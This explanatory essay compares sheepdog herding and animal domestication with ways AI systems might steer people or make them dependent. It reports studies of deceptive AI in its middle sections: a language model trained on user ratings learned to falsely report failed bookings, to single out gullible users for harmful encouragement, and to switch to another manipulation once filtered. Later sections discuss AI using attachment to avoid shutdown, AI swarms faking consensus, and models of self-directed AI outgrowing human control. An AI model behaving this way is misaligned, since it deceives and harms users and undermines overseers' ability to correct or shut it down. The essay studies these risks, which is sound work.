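new direction = 1.05 × towards its neighbours + 1 × away from the dog + 2 × away from any sheep closer than two metres + 0.5 × the way it was already going + 0.3 × a random nudge

"Towards its neighbours" means towards the middle of a certain number of the nearest sheep. This pull is slightly stronger than the push from the dog, so the sheep bunch up when the dog arrives instead of scattering. Real sheep also bunch up, probably because an animal in the middle of a flock is safer from predators than one at the edge.

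The dog repeats the following steps, moving one and a half times as fast as the sheep.

1. If any sheep is within six metres, stand still. Going closer tends to split the flock.
2. Otherwise, find the centre of the flock and check whether every sheep is within a set distance of it. The distance grows with the size of the flock and is about 43 metres for a hundred sheep.
3. If at least one sheep is too far out, go to a spot just behind the furthest one, so that it runs back towards the centre. Strömbom and colleagues call this collecting.
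4. If they are all close enough, go to a spot behind the whole flock, on the side away from the destination, so that the flock moves towards it. This is driving.

The simulated dog weaves from side to side behind the flock, as real dogs do, without being programmed to. It weaves because sheep keep drifting off at the edges while it drives the flock, and it has to collect them. Some earlier models included weaving as a rule and typically needed several dogs for more than about 40 sheep, whereas a single real dog can manage 80 or more.

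For the comparison, the researchers put GPS loggers on 46 merino sheep and a trained Kelpie, an Australian working breed, in a five-hectare field in South Australia. The dog brought the flock to the gate in three trials on separate days, with little guidance beyond the command "bring them home". It divided its time between collecting and driving in similar proportions to the simulated dog, and both were most often about ten metres from the centre of the flock. This is decent evidence that the procedure resembles what dogs do, but it comes from one experienced dog and three trials, and the researchers had set the simulation's parameters to mimic real animals. Another set of rules might fit equally well.

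The procedure fails if the sheep pay attention to too few of their neighbours. In simulations, it succeeded every time when each sheep was drawn to at least 53% of the flock. It became unreliable below that level and rarely worked far below it. Sheep that stay close to only a handful of others form separate groups, which the dog can't herd as a single flock.

Strömbom and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having the dog bring in one nearby group at a time. With 201 sheep, each responding to only 20 others, the dog brought in the whole flock in 56 of 100 runs. When it failed, it typically got stuck between two or more groups, but it had usually brought in most of the sheep.

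### Small flocks and indecision

Five sheep are harder to herd than fifty, which is why sheepdog competitions use small flocks. A lone sheep runs from the dog, and a sheep in a large flock heads for the middle. In a group of five, each sheep keeps switching between running away and following the others.

*Controlling noisy herds* (Chakrabortty and Bhamla 2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2026) uses videos of sheepdog trials and a mathematical model to study how dogs cope with this. In the model, each of five sheep faces one of four directions, and at any moment it copies another sheep, reacts to the dog, or turns at random. Two ratios, both named after handlers' slang, describe the situation. "Pressure" is how strongly a sheep facing the dog reacts to it, divided by how strongly sheep copy each other. "Lightness" is how strongly a sheep standing side-on to the dog reacts, divided by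 how strongly one facing it does. Light sheep react to the dog from either position, while very heavy ones react only when facing it.

More pressure made the model sheep line up sooner but didn't affect how long they stayed lined up, which depended only on how often they turned at random. So a dog can't keep a small flock lined up by threatening it more, but it can wait for the sheep to face the right way and then act quickly. Georgia Tech's *Controlling Noisy Herds*, a summary from the researchers' laboratory, reports that in 82% of cases in the videos, sheep moved only after they had lined up correctly. When any sheep turned off course, the flock stopped 83% of the time. In Scientific American's *What AI-herding scientists can learn from watching ‘sheepdog YouTube’*, Bhamla compares the technique to raising the sails on a gusty day only when the wind is blowing your way.

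Indecision even helps with "shedding", in which the dog and its handler split the five sheep into groups of three and two. When the researchers replaced the indecisive sheep with ones that averaged all their influences, nobody could split the flock. The averaging sheep were easier to herd when there was little randomness. When there was a lot, they never reached the target, while the indecisive sheep reached it slowly.

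The model leaves out a good deal. Its sheep can walk through each other and don't remember where they have been, as computational biologist Ted Pavlic points out in Nautilus' *The Magic of Herding*. In the same article, Raissa D'Souza, a professor of computer science and engineering, warns that the results apply to small groups that switch randomly between two states, not to every small, unpredictable group. The lack of memory matters most when applying the model to people.

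### Control through an intermediary

A shepherd can move a hundred sheep without going near them by giving a dog half a dozen commands. The usual ones in English are "come-bye" (circle the sheep clockwise), "away" (circle them anticlockwise), "walk-up" (go straight towards them), "stand" (stop), "look back" (go back for any left behind) and "that'll do" (finish work). The dog decides exactly where to run and how close to get, and the sheep mostly keep together because they are attracted to each other.

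Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, tested how much the intermediary's skill contributes. They asked 24 people to herd 25 simulated animals into a pen in virtual reality, with 90 seconds per attempt. When participants steered the artificial dog with a joystick, they penned about 10 animals on average. When they instead gave it commands such as "flank left" and "drive" and let it find its own path around the flock, they penned about 20 and found the task less demanding. With either method, they penned more animals when the flock kept closer together.

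The joystick put people in much the same position as Grace's rider who commands every muscle, though ten of the 24 still preferred it. The intermediary can also be one of the flock. *Welfare of sheep and goats at slaughter* mentions trained leader sheep that the others follow from the pens, and notes that one person may struggle to hold back a single sheep that wants to join the rest.

The sheepdog doesn't need to know why the shepherd wants the flock at the gate, and a leader sheep presumably knows even less. If people can also be steered through intermediaries, an AI system could influence many people by influencing the few they follow, and those few might not know the AI's goal.

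### Imitation and alarm in people

Sheep move away from a threat and towards each other. The closest human reactions are alarm and imitation. People also want approval, so anyone who can supply it has another way to steer them.

There is good experimental evidence that people imitate each other. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly gave some new comments on a news site a single fake upvote. Those comments ended up with scores about 25% higher on average than comments left alone. A fake downvote had no such lasting effect, because other users tended to correct it.

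Alarm is harder to study in an experiment, but examples are easy to find. In September 2021, a shortage of lorry drivers closed a few British petrol stations. When motorists heard the news, they went out to fill their tanks, and their buying emptied many more stations within days. Each motorist was behaving fairly sensibly, given what the others were doing. Nobody was steering them, though, so the episode is more like a walker startling a flock of birds than a dog bringing sheep to a gate.

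The herding researchers did not test their models on people. Strömbom and colleagues suggest that a robot might one day herd people out of a smoke-filled room, where they can see little and tend to copy each other. Chakrabortty and Bhamla list opinion dynamics among the possible uses of their findings. The experiments show that people react in ways that could be used to steer them, but whoever does the steering must also be able to direct those reactions toward a chosen result.

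### Models that learn to win approval

The best evidence that an AI system can learn to do this comes from how companies train language models on people's approval. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to make highly rated responses more likely. Some of these ratings can come from users clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then favors whatever gets a thumbs-up, which may not be what helps the user.

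In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined what this pressure can lead to. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model from Meta, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. Some users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for giving it. Others asked it to book a ticket when the booking tool was broken, and tended to react badly if the model admitted this.

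Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had gone through. A less obvious response to the broken tool was to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from such hints and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Handlers at sheepdog trials similarly work out early whether their sheep are light or heavy, though not in order to harm them.

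Behaviour aimed at so few people is difficult to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained on a user population that was 2% susceptible scored the same as the original model. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the filtered model stopped lying to users about bookings but talked them out of booking instead.

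Another of their scenarios comes close to steering what people do outside the conversation. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them much more likely to go ahead. It learned this because the users who went ahead had a good time and gave better ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

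The users in these experiments were all simulated, and the researchers designed them so that manipulation would be rewarded. The experiments therefore don't measure how common such users are in reality. They do show that a model can learn to identify susceptible users and treat them differently, without any developer intending it, if doing so gets better ratings from them.

A milder version of the problem occurred in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI released a model update that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company withdrew it within days. Its explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the likely causes. Nobody found that the model had singled out gullible users, but Williams and colleagues had warned about training on this signal.

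### What flattery does to people

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter their users excessively. There is better evidence for its effects on real people than for the behaviour in the simulations. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common it is by giving 11 AI models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's users had decided that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but on average the models said that the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

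They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model set up either to take their side or not to. After eight rounds of conversation, those with the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they rated the model's answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In the version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, a single conversation reduced people's willingness to take responsibility.

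These were randomised experiments with people who had a stake in the answer, so the effect on their judgement is fairly well established. It is less clear that the effect amounts to steering. The researchers asked about intentions and did not check whether people later apologised. A model's verdict on a quarrel is also information that the user can weigh, so some of the effect may be persuasion. And a model that agrees with everyone pushes each person further towards the view they already held, which drives a group apart, whereas a herding dog keeps the flock together.

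Sycophancy does seem to make people more likely to use the model again. A company that trains on users' ratings, or keeps the versions people return to, will tend to get more sycophancy even if nobody there wants it. To get people to do anything else, a system would have to give or withhold approval depending on whether they did it. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this, though Williams and colleagues' smoking scenario has a little of it.

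### Coordinated AI personas

A single chatbot can steer people by giving them approval, but steering them through imitation takes a crowd. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that AI can now provide one. They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages, so investigators could spot them by their similarity. Each account in a swarm could join a different community, talk like its members for months and gradually make an opinion look more popular there than it is.

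This would use imitation much as the fake votes did, but on a far larger scale. Schroeder and colleagues call the result synthetic consensus. People judge what is normal or true partly by what others around them seem to think. This is normally reasonable, because many independent opinions are better evidence than one, but a thousand accounts run by one operator look like a thousand independent opinions.

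The danger is plausible, but the paper is a warning and reports no experiment with a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge this and say the harms would depend on how platforms, advertisers and moderators behave. They cite laboratory studies in which language models changed people's deep-seated beliefs, but persuading someone with arguments in a conversation doesn't show that a fake crowd could do the same. More than a year later, in October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which deals with Africa, still described what such swarms could do "in a plausible scenario".

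Earlier campaigns also give reason for caution. During the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, used human staff to run a large operation on Twitter. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the operation had other aims, such as spreading distrust, and that human staff are expensive and slow to try new approaches.

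They are probably right that AI removes much of the labor. Steering requires constant attention, so a shepherd can't do it in ten fields at once, but AI accounts can follow thousands of conversations day and night. However, the labor required may not have been the only reason the operation achieved so little. AI accounts still have to reach people outside the small group that already sees most of such content, and those people then have to react.

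Schroeder and colleagues mainly have in mind swarms that people operate to win an election or harass a journalist. The operator gives a few commands, the accounts work out the details, and the public imitates them. An AI system pursuing its own goals could use the same accounts, and evidence about how people respond to them would be relevant whether a person or an AI system was in control. No study of swarms shows whether an AI system would use them this way.

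### Whether people learn to resist

Sheep keep running from dogs even after many encounters, but people who discover that someone has been steering them usually get angry and change what they do. They can also warn others who have never met the manipulator. This is a serious objection, because steering depends on predictable reactions, and a reaction that changes on discovery is much harder to predict.

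But animals also learn, and good handlers rely on this. Cattle learn that a calm handler will back off when they go the right way, and they become easier to move. One specialist whom Grandin cites loaded bulls into a trailer without a chute by easing the pressure each time a bull looked at the trailer or stepped towards it. Learning makes driving harder only when the animals lose their fear altogether, and then they can often be led instead.

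Learning protects people only if they find out what happened. In the example of the broken booking tool, a traveller whose ticket doesn't exist will discover it at the airport at the latest, and will probably never trust that assistant again. But a traveller who stays at home because of a remark about the weather has no reason to suspect anything. Flattery may be even harder to learn from, because people in the experiments preferred the model that gave them worse advice. Even knowing about an influence may not be enough, since warnings did not remove the effect of the biased writing assistants.

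Suspicion can also spread too far. Schroeder and colleagues see some hope in the public's growing scepticism towards unverified content and in a return to accountable news outlets. But they point out that some manipulators may welcome being exposed, because people who think any stranger online could be a machine may stop trusting real people too. Such a public would be hard to steer towards a particular goal, but it would also struggle to organise against anything.

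Whoever does the steering can learn too. Schroeder and colleagues project that AI swarms could test many versions of a message and keep the ones that work. Williams and colleagues observed this kind of adjustment in training experiments. When a filter blocked one form of manipulation, the model settled on another that the filter missed.

### Groups that respond to few neighbours

In Strömbom's simulation, herding became unreliable when each sheep responded to fewer than about half of the others. By that standard, a country should be impossible to herd reliably, because most people take their cues from family, friends, colleagues and a few public figures, who are a tiny fraction of the population. Alarm or enthusiasm in one group may never spread to the next, and an attempt to gather one group can drive another away.

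Online platforms weaken this protection by showing people what the whole crowd is doing. Someone who sees that two million people have liked a post is, in a sense, responding to all of them at once. Like counts and lists of trending topics give everyone the same centre to move towards, and fake accounts can shift that centre. This may be why Schroeder and colleagues worry about swarms that like posts as well as write them.

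Using many dogs is another way to control animals that don't flock. Lama and di Bernardo (2024), in *Shepherding control and herdability in complex multiagent systems*, simulated targets that don't flock and move about at random when nobody is near. Several herders could still round them up, each chasing whichever nearby target was furthest from the goal. The number of herders needed grew only with the square root of the number of targets, so four times as many targets required about twice as many herders. At least for targets this simple, a lack of flocking means that more herders are needed, but it doesn't prevent control. AI accounts that each try to steer one small community would be more like these herders than like a single sheepdog.

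Unlike the targets, people have something to think about. *Network structure shapes consensus dynamics through individual decisions* (2026) reports experiments in which people in online networks developed a shared account of an event. The shape of the network affected what they agreed on, but it mattered less when the material had a complicated chain of causes, because people then spent longer exploring what they already knew. This suggests that a group is harder to steer through its connections alone when its members have a reason to think for themselves, though agreeing on an account of an event is quite different from being herded.

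Lama and di Bernardo also found that fewer targets can be harder to control than many. When herders could see only what was near them and the targets were too thinly spread, the herders lost track of distant targets, and it took more herders to find them. People who leave large platforms for small private groups may gain some similar protection, because outsiders can see less of what they do. Schroeder and colleagues list this move among the trends that could reduce the harm. They add that private groups hear less from people who disagree with them and are unevenly moderated, so an AI account that got into one might meet little resistance.

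## Control through dependency

Animals that need something from people tend to stay near them and tolerate handling. A hungry horse will walk to the gate by itself for whoever is carrying a bucket of feed, whereas a flock has to be steered by a sheepdog that is there in the field. Biologists disagree about whether needing people amounts to being under their control, as part of a long dispute over what domestication is.

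### What makes an animal domestic

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, call a population domestic if it cannot sustain itself outside environments created by human activity, whether or not people want it there or control it. Their scale has "obligate recluses" at one end, such as the wolves of northern Canada, which thrive where there are hardly any people. Near the other end are "human exploiters", which do well around people but would survive without them. Only the populations at the far end, which would die out without people, count as domestic.

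*What is domestication?* (Purugganan, 2022) defines domestication as arising from a mutually beneficial relationship in which one species controls another's reproductive success, or fitness, to gain resources or services. Insects can also be domesticators under this definition. Purugganan doubts that humans are domesticated, because no other species has controlled human fitness.

In *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025) compare about fifty definitions, with conditions such as benefit to people, intention or ownership. They keep only the requirements that the change be heritable and happen across a population. They count any such change that results from interactions with humans as domestication, which includes changes in garden weeds, birds at a feeder and people themselves. They find Purugganan's definition too narrow, and ask whether flowering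 plants have domesticated the pollinators they feed.

Applying the three definitions to four animals gives roughly these answers.

| | Cannot sustain itself without human surroundings | Another species controls its fitness | Has changed heritably through contact with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Yes, except dingoes | Yes for managed breeds, doubtful for street dogs | Yes, including dingoes |
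| Bedbugs | Probably | No | Probably |
| Pigs | No | Yes on farms | Yes |
| Horses | No | Yes where people breed them | Yes |

Some researchers have reservations about a definition that includes bedbugs and leaves out horses. *Dogs. Bedbugs. Corn. They all have this one thing in common* (Brookshire, 2025) quotes the evolutionary biologist Eben Gering, who points out that biologists already call animals that depend fully on people "obligate synanthropes". The archaeobotanist Amy Bogaard asks where human surroundings end, now that people have changed the climate.

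Dependency and control usually go together on a farm, but each can exist without the other. Bedbugs live only in human structures, yet people have been trying to get rid of them for centuries. Horses can live without people, but a rider can still control where one goes.

### Three pathways to domestication

*The Evolution of Animal Domestication* (Larson and Fuller, 2014) uses the archaeologist Melinda Zeder's scheme of three pathways by which animals came to live with people.

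On the commensal pathway, wild animals came to human camps to eat food waste, or to eat smaller animals that were feeding on it. Less fearful animals got more of the food because they let people come closer before running away. Over many generations, the population adapted to living near people, who later began to confine the animals and manage their breeding. Dogs are the standard example. Chickens seem to have started similarly. Lord and colleagues describe junglefowl that came to dry fields for the rice more than 500 years before people regularly ate the birds.

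The prey pathway began with hunting. By about 10,000 years ago, people in the Fertile Crescent were killing mostly young males of several species and sparing the females, which could produce more young. Bones from one site in Israel suggest that people had already overhunted cattle and pigs, so they may have only wanted to keep their meat supply from shrinking further. They gradually went from managing the hunt to managing herds, and then to controlling what the animals ate and how they bred.

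On the directed pathway, people set out to domesticate a wild species, using what they knew from earlier domestications. *A longitudinal study of phenotypic changes in early domestication of house mice* gives mink and silver foxes as examples.

*The domestication of South American camelids*, a review of llamas and their relatives, explains how providing for animals can lead to controlling them. In its model, people first protected groups of wild guanacos from predators and helped them reach feeding areas, and the guanacos only got used to people. Later the animals came to associate people with food or shelter and became tame, which let people pen them and decide which ones bred. But the later stages don't always follow. According to *A workflow to design new directed domestication programs*, African donkey owners do little to manage their animals' breeding.

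If people are becoming dependent on AI, the closest match is probably the commensal pathway to domestication, because people come to AI for something useful and nobody has to capture them. The two cases are alike only in the order of events. Dogs became dependent through heritable change over thousands of years, whereas a person can forget how to read a map in a few years without any genetic change.

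### How provision becomes leverage

Feed gives a keeper the most direct leverage. In January, when there is little grass on the hill, a farmer can use hay to draw cattle down into a yard and onto a lorry. By May, when they have grass to eat, the same hay hardly attracts them. Shelter can give leverage in the same way. Polecats mostly live around farms and rubbish dumps without depending on them, but Lord and colleagues note that in the coldest parts of their range, polecats need warm buildings to survive the winter.

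Breeders have also produced animals whose bodies need human care. Broiler chickens, bred for fast growth and plenty of meat, reproduce poorly unless someone manages their feed closely. Some dog breeds have skeletons so deformed that they rarely produce healthy puppies without a vet. Merino sheep don't shed their wool, so they need people to shear them. A stray called Chris, found near Canberra in 2015, was carrying about 40 kilograms of wool.

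These needs make an animal dependent on people but don't direct its behaviour. Sheep need shearing, for example, but people don't withhold it to make them behave. For provision to direct behaviour, the keeper must be able to withhold it, the animal must have no easy alternative, and what the animal gets must depend on what it does. A bucket of oats meets these conditions for a few minutes, even with a horse that could live wild. A bulldog needs a vet all its life, but the care it gets usually doesn't depend on how it behaves. The strength of a need is therefore a poor guide to how much control it gives people.

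### Feral populations as a test

Escaped populations show whether a species really depends on people. Lord and colleagues cite an estimate that free-living pigs do $800 million of damage a year in the United States, and large numbers of pigs, horses, goats and donkeys thrive despite intensive culling. These species get a great deal from people on farms, but they can evidently survive without human help.

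Whether an animal depends on people can vary with which other species live around it, as house cats show. In a Mediterranean forest with scattered farms, researchers ran camera traps over 4,000 nights and photographed cats only at farms that were still in use. Lord and colleagues found no self-sustaining population of house cats away from human surroundings anywhere in the cats' original Eurasian range. In Australia, where cats lack their natural competitors, they live even in the Gibson Desert.

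Some dogs have also stopped needing people. Dingoes descend from domestic dogs but evolved to survive in the Australian wild, so Lord and colleagues don't count them as domestic. Spengler and colleagues do, arguing that evolution can't be reversed and that a feral population keeps its history. Lord and colleagues' classification is more useful for understanding dependency, because dingoes don't need people to feed them.

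Dependency can also arise without any change in the animal. Western honeybees nest in both hollow trees and human structures. If people destroyed the bees' natural habitat, the same bees would depend on human structures. Customers become similarly dependent on a bank's app when the bank closes its branches.

The test has one serious limitation because it considers only whether a population would survive. Pigs as a species would survive if every farmer disappeared tomorrow, but a pig in a locked shed would starve. Similarly, humanity managed without AI until recently and could do so again as a species, but the change might not be bearable for the people who had to live through it.

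### Dependent on whom?

Lord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 76% and 83% of all dogs live outside direct human control. Many of these dogs live on what people throw away. They depend on people in general, but no single person can make a street dog do much by withholding rubbish, because the dog can find more in the next street. A pet dog in a flat gets all its food from one household, which can decide when it eats, where it sleeps and whether it goes out.

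Two parties can depend on each other unequally. A dairy farmer lives off the herd and can't let it starve. But the farmer can do without any one cow, while each cow depends on that particular farmer, so the farmer has leverage over every cow. To have similar leverage over the farmer, the cows would have to withhold their milk together.

### Skills

For a skill, the closest equivalent to a feral population is a worker who has to do without the tool. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues made this comparison among doctors in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), which Zhou reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one.

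In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that helps doctors detect such growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 performed without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Budzyń and Marcin Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop appeared among most of the doctors and "points to a genuine change in behavior". Fortune reports that Romańczyk suspects overreliance on AI was partly responsible (Rogelberg, 2025).

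The finding is suggestive, but before-and-after comparisons can mislead in many ways. Zhou's main worry is that the patients in the two periods differed. The second period had more men, who were more likely to have adenomas, but that should have raised the rate. Other differences may remain. The researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find, and there were too few colonoscopies to analyse each doctor separately. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

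Later evidence is mixed. In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one hospital for three years and found that their detection rates without AI kept improving, especially among those who were already good. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, points out that the rate of invasive cancer found without AI was more than double the rate found with it. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors by pointing out trivial growths. If so, doctors would miss cancers while using the tool, whether or not they lose any skill. The study wasn't randomised, so this too needs checking.

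Doctors also have good reason to use such tools. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' facilities, in which AI raised detection rates whatever the doctor's skill. But Zhou's own unit at Stanford tried a device for three months, found adenomas in 40.1% of colonoscopies with it and 41.8% without it, and stopped using it.

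It is therefore uncertain whether doctors lose this skill, and losing it would only make them dependent on the device. Zhou's unit could send the device back because its doctors still did the job just as well without it. If they had forgotten how, the unit would have been in a weaker position with the supplier, for instance when the price went up. Even then, neither the supplier nor the software would be close to directing what the doctors do.

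### Attachment

People can also come to depend on an AI model for companionship. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that many users found unusually warm, with GPT-5. Some users said they had lost a friend or a partner, and after they protested, OpenAI restored the old model to paying customers within days. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT permanently, after saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

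The two withdrawals resemble the dairy farmer's position. In 2025, enough customers complained at once that OpenAI reversed its decision. By 2026, the people who remained attached to the model needed it far more than OpenAI needed them, and they couldn't keep it. Both times, the company decided what to provide, without input from the model. There is no sign that GPT-4o was trying to make people defend it, but their attachment helped keep it in service after OpenAI had tried to retire it. A system with the goal of avoiding shutdown could benefit from the same loyalty.

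Protests come from the most committed users, so they don't show how common strong attachment is. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, is a better source for that. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, looking for ones that could disempower the user by leading them to hold distorted beliefs, make judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in practical work such as programming. In some, the model wrote a user's personal messages in full, and the user appeared to send them unchanged.

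With hundreds of millions of users, even one in a thousand conversations adds up to a lot. Users also tended to rate the potentially disempowering conversations more highly, which fits the experiments on flattery. The study relied on an AI classifier and mostly measured the potential for harm, because the researchers couldn't observe what happened to users afterwards. Handing over a decision also doesn't necessarily make a user easier to direct towards someone else's goal. But a person who asks an AI model to write every difficult message gives it a good deal of influence over what their friends read.

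### Institutions

An institution will switch off a misbehaving system only if it expects leaving the system on to do more harm than losing it. The harm from losing it can grow for years without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose an AI system takes over a bank's lending decisions. The loan officers find other jobs, and new staff never learn the work. Other programs start to use the system's output, and the bank sets its prices assuming that each decision costs a few pence. After ten years, the bank can still switch off the system, but doing so would leave it unable to lend money the next morning.

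Outages in ordinary software give some idea of the disruption that switching off a widely used AI system could cause. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system over a weekend, and up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days. In both cases everybody wanted the service restored as fast as possible. A regulator that proposed to switch off a working but untrustworthy AI system would have to argue for causing similar disruption on purpose.

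Managers may therefore keep running a system that they know is making bad decisions, because switching it off would do more damage or because nobody can tell which would be worse. People would then have lost much of their control over the system, but it would not yet control them, since being irreplaceable doesn't by itself let it adjust what anyone does. For that, it would need the ability to vary its service according to how people behave, and a goal that this would serve. *Gradual disempowerment*, the idea that people lose influence step by step as institutions come to need them less, requires neither this ability nor such a goal.

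### When AI depends on people

AI systems also depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask whether this dependence could lead AI systems to benefit people even if nobody designed them to. They use a mathematical model in which some kinds of AI leave more copies than others, and they don't assume that the systems plan anything.

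The model follows "lineages" of AI instances that share the same weights and infrastructure. An aligned instance spends a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to people, while a self-directed one spends everything on making more copies, so self-directed instances multiply faster in ordinary times. But in each round of training and deployment, a shock, such as a failure in the shared infrastructure, hits the whole lineage at once with probability *p*. People then restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they direct their help. The lineage may also have some ability to restore itself, and *a* is that ability divided by people's ability to restore it.

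Helping people works like insurance in this model. It costs something in every ordinary round and pays out after a shock. Because growth compounds, a lineage that a single shock nearly wipes out can lose to one that grows more slowly but survives, so the lineages that do best may contain a mixture of both kinds of instance. When *s* is above one half and people give no rewards in ordinary times, the aligned share that natural selection favours is

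aligned share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*a*/(2*s* − 1)

with anything below zero counting as zero and anything above one as one. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is what leaks away because people restore some self-directed instances by mistake, and the third is what the lineage no longer needs from people because it can repair itself.

Suppose that shocks come in 2% of rounds and helping uses 10% of an instance's resources. If people never make a mistake and the lineage can't restore itself, the favoured share is 20%. If people are right 90% of the time, the share drops to about 8%, and below roughly 86% accuracy it is zero. Even if people are always right, the share falls to zero once the lineage can do about a fifth as much restoring as they can. So dependence gives people leverage only if they can tell who deserves their help, much as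 a farmer can't use feed to discourage kicking without knowing which cow kicked over the milk pail.

These conditions can stop holding over time. A lineage that gets good enough at self-repair invests in that instead and stops helping people altogether. A growing AI population can also spread a fixed amount of human help so thinly that it no longer matters. Checking AI behaviour burdens those who do it but benefits everyone, so people may leave it to others. Rewarding aligned instances in ordinary times helps a great deal, because a large enough reward can make full alignment the best strategy even when shocks are rare.

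Some alignment may not be enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of illustrative values for a case in which AI couldn't restore itself and there were no ordinary rewards. The favoured share reached the level required for human survival in only 2.4% of them. Adding a reward worth 20% of an instance's normal output raised this to 36.4%. They caution that these figures aren't real-world probabilities.

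Under the model's assumptions, mutual dependence prevents AI from driving the human population to zero if AI can't restore itself at all and people's ability to restore it shrinks as their numbers fall. As the human population declines, each shock does more damage to the AI population, until the pressure on people eases. This protection disappears once AI can repair itself well enough to keep growing without people.

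### Too little independence

Lo and Zhao also model how selection acts on people's ability to manage without AI. Keeping that ability is a disadvantage of size *k* in normal times and helps only when AI fails. In a generation with such a failure, only people who have kept it leave offspring. If failures happen in a fraction *q* of human generations, selection favours a share *q*/*k* of people keeping the ability (up to a maximum of one), so rarer failures leave fewer people independent.

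People also need that independence to control AI, because the penalty they can impose on self-directed systems is proportional to it. In one of the paper's examples, independence carries a 30% loss, helping people reduces an AI instance's copying by 20%, and fully independent people could cut a self-directed instance's copying by half. At least 40% of people's capacity must then stay independent, or self-directed AI will outgrow compliant AI. If AI fails once in 500 rounds of training and deployment, and 25 rounds fit into a human generation, the formula gives an independent share of about 16%, so selection preserves some independence but less than control requires. The share falls further as AI becomes more reliable, since a hospital whose diagnostic software never fails has little reason to pay for practice without it.

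Lo and Zhao acknowledge how much their model simplifies. Instances in a lineage act independently, although they could well coordinate. They assume AI's effects on human population growth without explaining how these would come about. AI behaviour mostly adjusts at once to whatever selection favours, and no system reasons strategically about its own survival. Nobody has good estimates of the model's main quantities.

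The part about human independence needs the most caution, because it treats independence as a trait that parents pass on, with failures deciding who has children. Skills change much faster, through training, hiring and habit. The same reasoning seems more plausible for competing firms, because one that pays for a backup it never uses may lose business to one that doesn't. Unlike the people in this model, however, firms can agree on a common standard, and governments can require one. Lo and Zhao suggest that institutions may have to preserve more independence than individual incentives would.

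### Reliance without control

People may reasonably doubt that relying on AI is a step towards being controlled by it, because they have always relied on technology and it has mostly been good for them. Few people in cities could feed themselves for a month without lorries and refrigerators, but these machines don't control them. Calculators made people worse at long division without giving anyone power over them.

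This is right about most cases, and a good reason not to count every lost skill as a loss of control. A refrigerator has no goals and can't make its service conditional on what its owner does. But reliance can be harmless for decades and then become leverage when a supplier decides to use it. European countries bought Russian gas for many years as an ordinary product. After Russia cut deliveries in 2022, they had to find other suppliers quickly and at great expense. Russian pipeline gas fell from over 40% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021 to about 8% in 2023. Like the pigs, Europe turned out to be less dependent than many had feared, but nobody could be sure of that beforehand.

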